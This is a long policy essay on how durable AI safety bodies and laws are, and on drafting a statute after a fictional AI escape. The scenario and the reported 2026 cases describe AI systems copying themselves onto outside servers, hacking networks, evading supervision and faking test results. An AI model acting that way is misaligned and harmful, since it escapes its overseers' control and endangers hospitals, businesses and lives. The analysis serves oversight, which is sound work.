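Policy analysts usually compare proposals by criteria such as cost-effectiveness and fairness, and consider politics mainly to judge whether a bill can pass. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) argue that analysts should also ask whether a law will build support after it passes. They offer a checklist of risks and warning signs, and apply it to the Affordable Care Act. That law gives people insurance they can use, so some of them would notice if it were repealed. For safety rules, analysts first have to ask whether anyone would notice a repeal.

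| Question | Worrying answer | What the drafter can add |
|---|---|---|
| Who will notice a cut? | Only the agency's own staff | A council of workers or residents with guaranteed funding and access to inspection reports |
| Who has money at stake in keeping the rule? | Nobody, because every company would save from repeal | Equipment phased in by age or size, approved contractors, lower liability for companies that comply |
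| Who has standing to sue? | Nobody with a concrete injury | Duties with dates, and a right to sue for workers, neighbours, local governments and companies that have complied |
| What data must be published? | One national total a year | Inspections, exemptions and violations for each site |
| When do people see a benefit? | After decades without an accident | A visible improvement within a year, such as working alarms near every plant |

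A law can grant standing, the legal right to bring a case, but in American federal courts that is not always enough. The person suing must also show a concrete injury, and a slightly higher chance of an accident may not count. A company that bought expensive equipment to comply and then lost business to an exempted competitor should find it easier to show an injury. Alaska's councils are a weak model for this, because the act bars them from suing except over their contracts.

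People who use published data can become defenders of the rule that requires it. In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress required American plants to report their toxic releases publicly, and King and Lenox later used such reports to test Responsible Care. In 2006, EPA let more plants file a shorter, less detailed form. A dozen states sued, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. The figures were useful to people who had no part in the original law. Drafters can encourage such use by requiring data for each site in the same format every year.

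The checklist can also help in bargaining over expiry dates. Patashnik advised the Niskanen Center to put short time limits on programmes with strong constituencies, and to make those with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible, or at least ten years long. In a chemical safety law, for example, grants to help companies buy new tanks could expire after five years, because the companies would ask for more.

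## How existing AI safety bodies and laws would hold up

Governments set up the first bodies devoted to AI safety in 2023. These bodies test whether the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, and whether they could escape their operators' control. The European Union passed a law on frontier models in 2024, and California and New York did so in 2025.

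Most of these institutions were created in response to warnings about future harm, not after a disaster. They are also less than five years old, roughly the age at which American agencies seem to be most at risk, so their survival so far is little evidence that they will last. Their legal form, their funding and what governments have already done to them are better guides.

### The American testing centre

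The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. No statute established the institute. Companies gave it access to their models voluntarily, and it could not delay a release.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute survived its first change of government, in January 2025, although President Trump soon ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards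 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Lewis would count all of this as survival, because a change of name alone is not a termination. But the centre shows more serious signs of erosion. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director took over as acting head. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

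The centre is also losing its distance from the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, and they may be right. But the White House could then hold back an awkward finding without closing the centre, and outsiders might never learn of the finding.

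In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill dies unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

A statute should make the centre somewhat more likely to last. The centre resembles the least durable design in the worked example from Lewis's model, a non-regulatory body with one head and no statute. There, such a body has about a 49 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and a statute raises that to about 63 per cent.

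The bill would do less to secure the centre's budget. It authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The Chemical Safety Board spent seven years with a statute and almost no money, so supporters of the centre should treat getting a statute and getting funding as separate problems.

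### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal AI task force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members the article lists, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also hold senior government posts. Trump had not said at the time what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). In November the White House said he had formally established it.

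The president or his successor can end the task force at any time. It's debatable whether it counts as a safety body, since its main stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI.

The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that leading companies signed a separate accord that day. The accord is the closest thing here to a post-disaster rule, because it followed alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to the story carried by ABC News.

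American policy on AI has also changed direction without an election. Klare describes two directives from June 2026, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum, as more cautious than the light regulation of 2025. The president could drop this more cautious approach as easily as he adopted it.

### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute also opened in November 2023, under a Conservative government. Labour kept the institute after winning the general election eight months later. British executive agencies usually fare worse after a change of government. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on security and crime rather than bias or free speech.

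The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament and fund it from the department's budget, so they could shrink or close it the same way. In late 2024 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, planned a bill that would have made it a separate public body, but the government put the bill off. Its best protection so far is that both main parties have wanted it. Their support could protect the institute better than a statute would, because a new majority can repeal a statute quickly, but it would not help much under a government of another party.

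### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is much harder to remove than anything described so far. As a regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member countries. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose changes to it. The European Parliament and at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population must then agree, so an election in one country cannot undo the act. It has no expiry date, but the Commission must review it every four years, which is the arrangement that suits a safety law best.

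The AI Office, which supervises the largest models, is less secure than the AI Act because the Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024 and can reorganise it. But the act gives the Commission itself the legal duties and the power to fine companies, so those duties and powers would remain if the office closed. The office's money comes from the EU budget, whose current seven-year plan ends in 2027.

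Lawmakers have already delayed part of the EU's AI Act. Its rules for most "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws cover, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and the Parliament and member governments agreed in 2026.

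The default favoured the rules here, since they would take effect on time unless opponents passed a new law to stop them. Opponents got that law in less than a year because the Commission, the Parliament and the governments all wanted it. Extra veto points don't protect rules when everyone who holds a veto has changed their mind. It probably also mattered that companies faced a common deadline and many had not yet spent the money to comply, as with the American railways and automatic braking.

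Unfinished standards are a fair reason for some delay, but they are not evidence that the systems are safer than lawmakers thought in 2024. The delay also did not change the rules on frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

It is too early to say how well the high-risk rules work. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 publicly reported AI incidents since 2020 and in 77 per cent of them found no sign of the monitoring that the act requires. But the monitoring duty did not yet apply to those incidents, and many took place outside the EU, so the figure is better read as a measure of how little monitoring is visible where the law doesn't require it.

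On this measure, 87.5 per cent of the incidents that companies found through their own monitoring were at least partly compliant, against 5.3 per cent of those that outsiders found. Much of that gap arises because the researchers judged whether monitoring existed partly by how the incident came to light. The more useful figure is that outsiders, such as journalists, users and regulators, found 456 of the 480 incidents. A database of public incidents will exaggerate their share, but the figure still suggests that fewer failures will come to light when the press loses interest in AI.

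### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on particular bills but recommended more transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which is less strict than the bill he vetoed but includes all three.

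California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The strictest duties cover companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of any such company's yearly revenue. The state pays for enforcement from its ordinary budget. The law has no expiry date, and repealing it would take both houses of the legislature and normally the governor's signature.

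New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. If it charges AI developers too, New York's oversight will have steadier funding than California's.

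Bommasani and colleagues argue that early design choices tend to shape later ones, and New York's decision to follow California is a small example. They also recommend a way to update the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers. Both state laws define a frontier model partly by the amount of computing used to train it, above 10²⁶ operations. As methods improve, developers may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing, and the laws would then cover less of the danger unless they were amended. California's technology department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Updates are easier in the EU, where the Commission can change the act's threshold itself. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months, much like tacit acceptance in shipping.

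The greatest danger to both laws is Congress, which can override state law. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs to persuade either judges or Congress.

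AI developers could argue in court that SB 53 violates their right to free speech by making them publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of another Californian law, which required social media companies to report on their content policies, including how they define hate speech, probably violated that right. The state would have a better case this time, because facts about safety tests are less a matter of opinion than definitions of hate speech.

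### What the companies have set up themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum pays for safety research, and its members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats. Its members fund it, so no government can close it by cutting its budget. It has two of the conditions that helped the nuclear industry police itself, a small membership and some shared exposure to an accident. But it does not inspect its members' work or punish them, and no American regulator backs it with a general power to shut down an unsafe model.

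Each large developer also has its own safety policy, which lists the safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits these policies with clear triggers and firm promises to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. Mengesha's main criticism is that each policy covers only the company's own actions, with no agreed plan for how companies and governments would respond together in an emergency.

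Companies can also easily withdraw these promises. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same danger threshold without them. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. This is a free-rider problem, which no company can solve by improving its own policy.

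SB 53 helps a little by making it illegal for a company to violate its published framework. But the company may still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### International bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms and publish an annual report, but they cannot inspect a company or recommend binding rules. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The American vote did not affect the panel's existence, but the UN is short of money, partly because the United States has been slow to pay its dues.

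National testing institutes started an international network in November 2024, with ten founding members. It has no treaty, and a government can leave by no longer attending. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, as the American and British institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The network relies on its member institutes for resources, so it can't be much stronger than they are.

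### The most exposed and the sturdiest

The ratings below are judgements based on the features that went with survival elsewhere.

| Body or law | Change of government | Loss of attention | Loss of money | Legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Weak: no statute when the bill left committee | Weak: no permanent head, no new reports | Weak: small yearly appropriation | Strong: its tests are voluntary |
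| Super Intelligence Force | Weak: belongs to one president | Weak: no known duties | Fair: its members have other posts | Strong: no known powers to contest |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fair: survived 2024, but has no statute | Fair: both main parties have backed it | Fair: well funded, but ministers can cut it | Strong: its tests are voluntary |
| EU AI Act and AI Office | Strong: repeal needs many consents | Fair: duties continue, but some dates have slipped | Fair: depends on the next EU budget | Fair: companies can contest fines |
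| California's SB 53 | Fair: hard to repeal, but Congress can override it | Fair: duties continue if the attorney general enforces them | Fair: cheap to run | Fair: free speech and federal power |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fair: as in California | Unknown: not yet in force | Fair: could improve with industry fees | Fair: as in California |
| Frontier Model Forum and company policies | Fair: no government runs them | Weak: companies can rewrite them | Fair: rich members, voluntary support | Fair: competition law limits joint action |
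| UN scientific panel | Fair: no single country can end it | Fair: must report every year | Weak: the UN is short of money | Strong: it only advises |
| Network of institutes | Weak: members can leave at will | Weak: no duties | Weak: relies on its members | Strong: no powers to contest |

The last column is a little misleading. The bodies that look safest from lawsuits are mostly those that can't make anyone do anything.

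The Super Intelligence Force is the most vulnerable, because a single person's decision created it and can end it. The US testing centre is next. It has a longer history and supporters in both parties, but it has already lost directors, published output and independence, even though it still formally exists. Company policies are a close third, because the people bound by them also write them.

The EU AI Act is the sturdiest, at least on paper. The 2026 delay showed that its deadlines can move, but those for general-purpose models have not moved so far. SB 53 is second. It has lasted a little over a year even though the president and many in Congress wanted to override laws like it, but the public record is still too short to judge how well it is enforced.

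### What January 2027 could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Their effect on these bodies is not yet known, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so the new majority will find it easier to block changes than to make them.

Divided government should make a law abolishing the testing centre less likely, as it did for the agencies Lewis studied. But the centre more urgently needs protection from reorganisation, which the president can order alone because the centre has no statute. Congress could attach conditions to the centre's funding, such as a duty to publish test results. It could also try to give the centre's leaders fixed terms, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* these would achieve little if the centre gained powers to enforce rules.

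New federal duties are possible. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who would normally become its chair, has proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers for harm, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Either would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.

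A bargain over state laws seems at least as likely. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a bill that would write the testing centre into law and add federal safety provisions for frontier models. In exchange, it would override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

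The override would expire after three years, which would favour safety rules. If Congress passed it in mid-2027 and then did nothing, the state laws would apply again in mid-2030. To prevent that, the companies would need to find a new majority in Congress within those three years. California and New York would have to keep enough staff in the meantime to start enforcing again.

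## Drafting a law after a serious AI incident

The following incident is fictional. An American company is testing an unreleased AI system. In March the system copies itself onto rented servers outside the company. For five weeks it breaks into business networks to get money and computing time, disrupting hospitals and fuel distributors, among others. Thirty-one people die, and the damage comes to about $12 billion. Engineers eventually shut down every known copy. The company blames a contractor who misconfigured the test environment, while outside researchers think the system learned in training to evade supervision.

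Suppose Congress had no federal law on frontier models in place, and that it will pay close attention until about September.

### What six months allows

Congress went through a milder version of this in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a House bill requiring companies to be able to shut their models down (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the next week. Nineteen days later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Interest picked up again after the midterm elections, and *The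 strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by early December. A drafter might get a second chance like that but shouldn't plan on it.

Six months is too short for a full investigation. The final report on the January 2025 air collision in Washington came out on 17 February 2026, more than a year after the crash, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026). The House and Senate passed different bills and still had not agreed on a final one by late July, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026).

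The law therefore has to work whichever explanation of the escape turns out to be right. A duty to isolate untested systems would help whether the contractor or the training was at fault. A ban on one training method would help only if the researchers are right, so it should wait for the investigation.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem* argues that crisis laws are made almost entirely from existing proposals. That is a good reason to draft a law before an incident. But Congress also took parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from old proposals, so a drafter should check a ready-made text against whatever facts are available.

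### How much a contained incident proves

Engineers' success in stopping the system is weaker evidence of good controls than some people will claim. Suppose good controls contain 90 per cent of escapes and poor ones 50 per cent, and that the two seemed equally likely before the incident. One successful containment raises the chance that the controls are good only from 50 to 64 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5)), and the escape itself should lower it again.

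The next system may also be harder to stop. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a disaster people survive will almost necessarily come from a much weaker AI than the kind that could kill everyone. This assumes that a superintelligent system would leave no chance of recovery, which many people dispute. Even without that assumption, containing one system is little evidence that people could contain a much more capable one.

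### Which nuclear comparisons hold

Legislators will probably look to nuclear precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that those writing about domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear methods, while those writing about international bodies were much more doubtful. The ratings below are judgements based on the review.

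| Nuclear precedent | How well it fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Operators must show that risks are below a set limit | Well | The principle suits any dangerous industry, though AI tests are less mature |
| Incident reports and investigations | Well | Both industries can learn from near misses |
| Operator liability with compulsory insurance | Partly | Damage from software is harder to trace |
| Control of uranium, with chips in its place | Partly | Few companies make advanced chips, but chips are harder to detect and a trained model can spread as a file |
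| An international inspectorate | Poorly | Software changes fast, private companies build it, and governments disagree about the risks |
| The nuclear arms race | Poorly | AI is a general-purpose technology, and only some of it is military |

Hatz argues that the poor fits are useful too, because they show drafters what not to copy.

### Fixed duties and adjustable details

A computing threshold can go out of date quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 9), far below the threshold in California and New York. The EU has a partial remedy. It presumes that models above 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold if they have equivalent capabilities, as Kierans, Rittichier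 and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*.

The draft law puts the duties in the statute and lets an agency update the technical details, subject to a minimum that only Congress can lower.

| Duty in the statute | What the agency can update | Minimum only Congress can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate untested systems and be able to shut down every copy | Security methods | A yearly shutdown drill with an outside observer |
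| Report any loss of control | Forms and examples | Notice within 24 hours, even if nobody suffers harm |
| Test systems before use, including use inside the company | Tests and pass marks | An outsider repeats the most important tests |
| Apply these duties to every developer that could build a system like the one that escaped | Computing and capability thresholds | The law always covers the ten developers that spend most on training |

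The law covers at least the top ten developers. Because this minimum is a ranking, technical progress doesn't make it obsolete. A small developer outside the top ten might still build something dangerous, so the agency also needs adjustable thresholds.

The testing duty covers internal use because the system in this incident never reached a customer. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never release some of them. A law that applied only on release would not cover the unreleased systems.

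The reporting duty counts loss of control as a reportable incident in itself because of events in 2026. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a health statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). California's law and two that take effect in January 2027, in New York and Illinois, define reportable incidents so narrowly that no breakout has clearly qualified. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills before Congress, does count loss of control as an incident (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

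Proposed deadlines for reporting an incident range from 24 hours to 15 days. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, while an earlier draft allowed 15 days. Another House bill allows seven days, according to PYMNTS. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recommends immediate notice, within 24 hours at most. The shortest deadline seems best for a brief first notice, with a full report to follow, because the Hugging Face hack would have been over well before a 15-day deadline.

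### Could the agency use its power to loosen the rules?

An agency that can update a law's threshold can also raise it until the law covers almost nobody. The House shutdown bill has this weakness. It would fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, but a federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A hostile administration could therefore exempt nearly everyone without changing the fines.

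The minimums in the draft would prevent that. The agency could tighten the rules and later reverse those changes, but it could not exempt the ten largest developers or extend the 24-hour deadline. It could still approve useless tests, because no minimum in a statute can rule out every bad test.

A general duty of care would help with that. In September 2026, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Courts can raise the standard of reasonable care as technology improves. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was liable for not carrying a working radio. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the owner was still liable because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. Under the draft,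 therefore, passing the agency's tests is not a complete defence in court. This leaves developers uncertain about their liability, because they can follow every published rule and still lose a lawsuit.

### The regulator and the investigators

The regulator should have its own statute. It should also have a single head rather than a commission, because the president can now dismiss commissioners anyway. All three bills before Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. A separate agency would be better, because Commerce also promotes American business, and that dual role is uncomfortably like Japan's arrangement before Fukushima. If Congress insists on Commerce, the head of the regulator should be able to stop a dangerous system without the secretary's consent.

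Incidents should be investigated by a body separate from both the companies and the regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. It also cites a proposal to separate reporting from liability, as aviation does. Under the draft law, lawyers could not use a company's incident report against it in court, but victims could still sue over the incident and prove their case with other evidence.

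The investigators would need legal power to get evidence, because a few companies hold most of it. After the Hugging Face hack, three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse training data after the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

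The draft gives investigators that access, requires companies to preserve their records, and sets deadlines of 90 days for interim findings and 18 months for a final report. It also requires publication, except for details that would help an attacker. EU law requires providers of AI systems to investigate incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically require them to report their findings.

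Regulators can easily ignore recommendations. The aviation regulator's failure to act on earlier recommendations contributed to the Washington collision, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. So the AI regulator would have to propose a rule based on each recommendation within a year, or publish its reasons for refusing, which a court could review.

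### Paying for it

For 2026, the NTSB requested $145 million for 445 staff, or about $326,000 per person including equipment and travel. An AI regulator would probably cost more per person because it would compete with AI companies for engineers. If the regulator and the investigators need 500 people at $500,000 each, they would cost $250 million a year. If the covered developers spend $100 billion a year on computing, a 0.25 per cent levy on that spending would cover the cost.

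The draft law's levy has no expiry date and is paid every quarter without anyone having to request the money. An earlier House draft authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, but only from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Obernolte's office. It would also have allowed fees, which could have continued after 2029. One of the about ten companies paying the levy might supply a third of the income, so the draft law gives companies no choice of regulator and charges nothing for individual approvals.

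### Expiry dates and emergency orders

The duties in the draft law have no expiry date, but each exemption covers one named system and ends after a year. If nobody renews it, the full duties apply to that system again, so neglect favours safety. The limits are needed because AI systems are valuable to companies and armed forces. Both will ask for exemptions, and each one will look reasonable by itself. Armed forces can report on their systems in secret to investigators with security clearance, but the containment duty still applies to those systems.

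The government also needs power to act during an emergency. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) criticized California for giving no public body the power to stop AI catastrophes, though the state requires companies to report them. According to TIME, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to be able to compel companies to share information and restrict public access to models.

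In June 2026 the US Commerce Department improvised with export controls, barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models after researchers found a way past one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The draft law instead creates a permanent power to order a shutdown, but each order ends after 30 days unless a judge extends it.

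Companies would also have to plan for emergencies. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators file "if-then" plans, stating what would trigger action and what they would do. Those that failed to act when a trigger was met would forfeit a bond. Someone would have to test the plans in realistic drills, though, or filing them could become a formality.

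The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would delay most of its measures for 18 months. That is a long time in AI, and an election could take place before the measures apply. The draft instead applies the reporting duty after 30 days, containment after 90 days and testing after nine months. Some early tests will be crude, but companies will have spent money on compliance before the next government can reconsider the law.

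### A treaty that starts small

An escaped AI system can run on servers in any country, so other governments need to hear about an escape quickly. The draft directs the president to seek a notification treaty, because governments agreed on one for nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl. The new treaty would require members to warn one another within 24 hours and help shut down copies on their territory.

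China may be readier to discuss AI emergencies with the United States than the two countries' rivalry suggests. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's official guidelines for AI emergencies cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues find the prevention measures underdeveloped, but the two countries would at least have similar things to discuss.

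Limits on training would be much harder to verify. Hatz reports that some researchers doubt inspectors could check software as well as they check nuclear material, while Mauricio Baker argues that the problem could become manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. Inspecting chips seems a reasonable place to start, but it won't find a stolen model running on ordinary rented servers.

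The great powers may not agree to limits on AI. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as a way to preserve American dominance. On one account that Hatz discusses, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The main duties therefore belong in the domestic statute, which would work without a treaty.

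### Liability, insurance and auditors

An incident may not make companies more careful. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is a cautionary example, because the United States responded by spending far more on research, as *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, using a model of a race to build advanced AI. In the model, a disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally, so fear of a disaster doesn't change the advantage of leading.

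Suppose leading is worth $100 billion to a company and following is worth $20 billion. A 30 per cent chance of a disaster that costs every company $50 billion lowers both figures by $15 billion, so the gap is still $80 billion. If the leader alone would also owe $200 billion in damages after the disaster, its expected gain falls by a further $60 billion and the gap shrinks to $20 billion. But damages of $12 billion, as in the fictional incident, would narrow the gap by only $3.6 billion. Liability for one moderate accident won't slow a race by itself, so the draft also needs the containment and testing duties.

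Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when an AI system acts by itself, because it requires proof that someone intentionally gained access. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties.

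The draft takes another rule from nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues report that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. Under a similar rule, the company in this incident could not escape liability by blaming its contractor. The draft also requires insurance. If the damage exceeds the responsible company's insurance, all developers covered by the law share the excess, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act.

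An industry body can share warnings and lend engineers, but it should not choose the auditors. Two of the three bills before Congress rely on private verification organisations. In the draft, the regulator assigns them, so a company can't choose a lenient one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have congressional auditors report each year on whether these organisations are still independent of the industry, a requirement worth copying.

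### Who would defend the law

Public opinion helps at first. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 per cent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But few of them would ever read a proposal to weaken a testing rule.

Hospitals, fuel distributors and cloud companies would be more dependable allies, because they bore losses from this incident and have lawyers. The draft gives them a council that receives a share of the levy and has access to incident reports. It also lets businesses sue a developer whose system breaks into their networks. Citizens cannot sue under the EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes, so enforcement depends more on the authorities.

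The draft also leaves stronger state laws in force, as all three bills would, so states with such laws can still enforce them if the federal regulator stops working.

### Early signs of failure

| Part of the law | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Adjustable tests | The agency has not changed a test in two years, or every system passes |
| Regulator | It has no permanent head for six months, or has never delayed a system |
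| Investigators | They wait more than a month for a model or its records |
| Levy | Staff numbers fall while the industry's spending grows |
| Dated exemptions | The regulator renews nearly all of them without new evidence |
| Treaty | Members learn of incidents from the press before a government tells them |
| Insurance and auditors | Careful and careless developers pay the same premium |
| Defenders | Only AI companies comment when the agency proposes to loosen a rule |

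### Strong limits now, or room to change course?

Some people would use the six months to pass much stronger limits. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of permanent limits argue that the next incident may be impossible to contain, and that companies and armies will find it harder to give up AI systems the more they depend on them. A weak law could also lead voters to think Congress has dealt with the problem.

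Others fear that Congress would pass the wrong law and be unable to fix it. Lawfare, a site on national security law, warned in 2026 that if the government lacks the expertise to respond to a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a crackdown may be its only option. Legislators could also misread the cause. If the contractor's mistake caused the escape, banning the suspected training method would not prevent another one.

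Strict rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. The MONITOR Act, the third bill before Congress, would require approval before any advanced model is released, and a large company can withstand that delay more easily than a new one.

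Both sides worry about deadlock. Supporters of strong limits think a temporary limit would lapse because Congress couldn't agree to renew it. Critics think a permanent one would stay in force because Congress couldn't agree to repeal it, even after investigators had shown it to be useless. A compromise has to give each side some protection.

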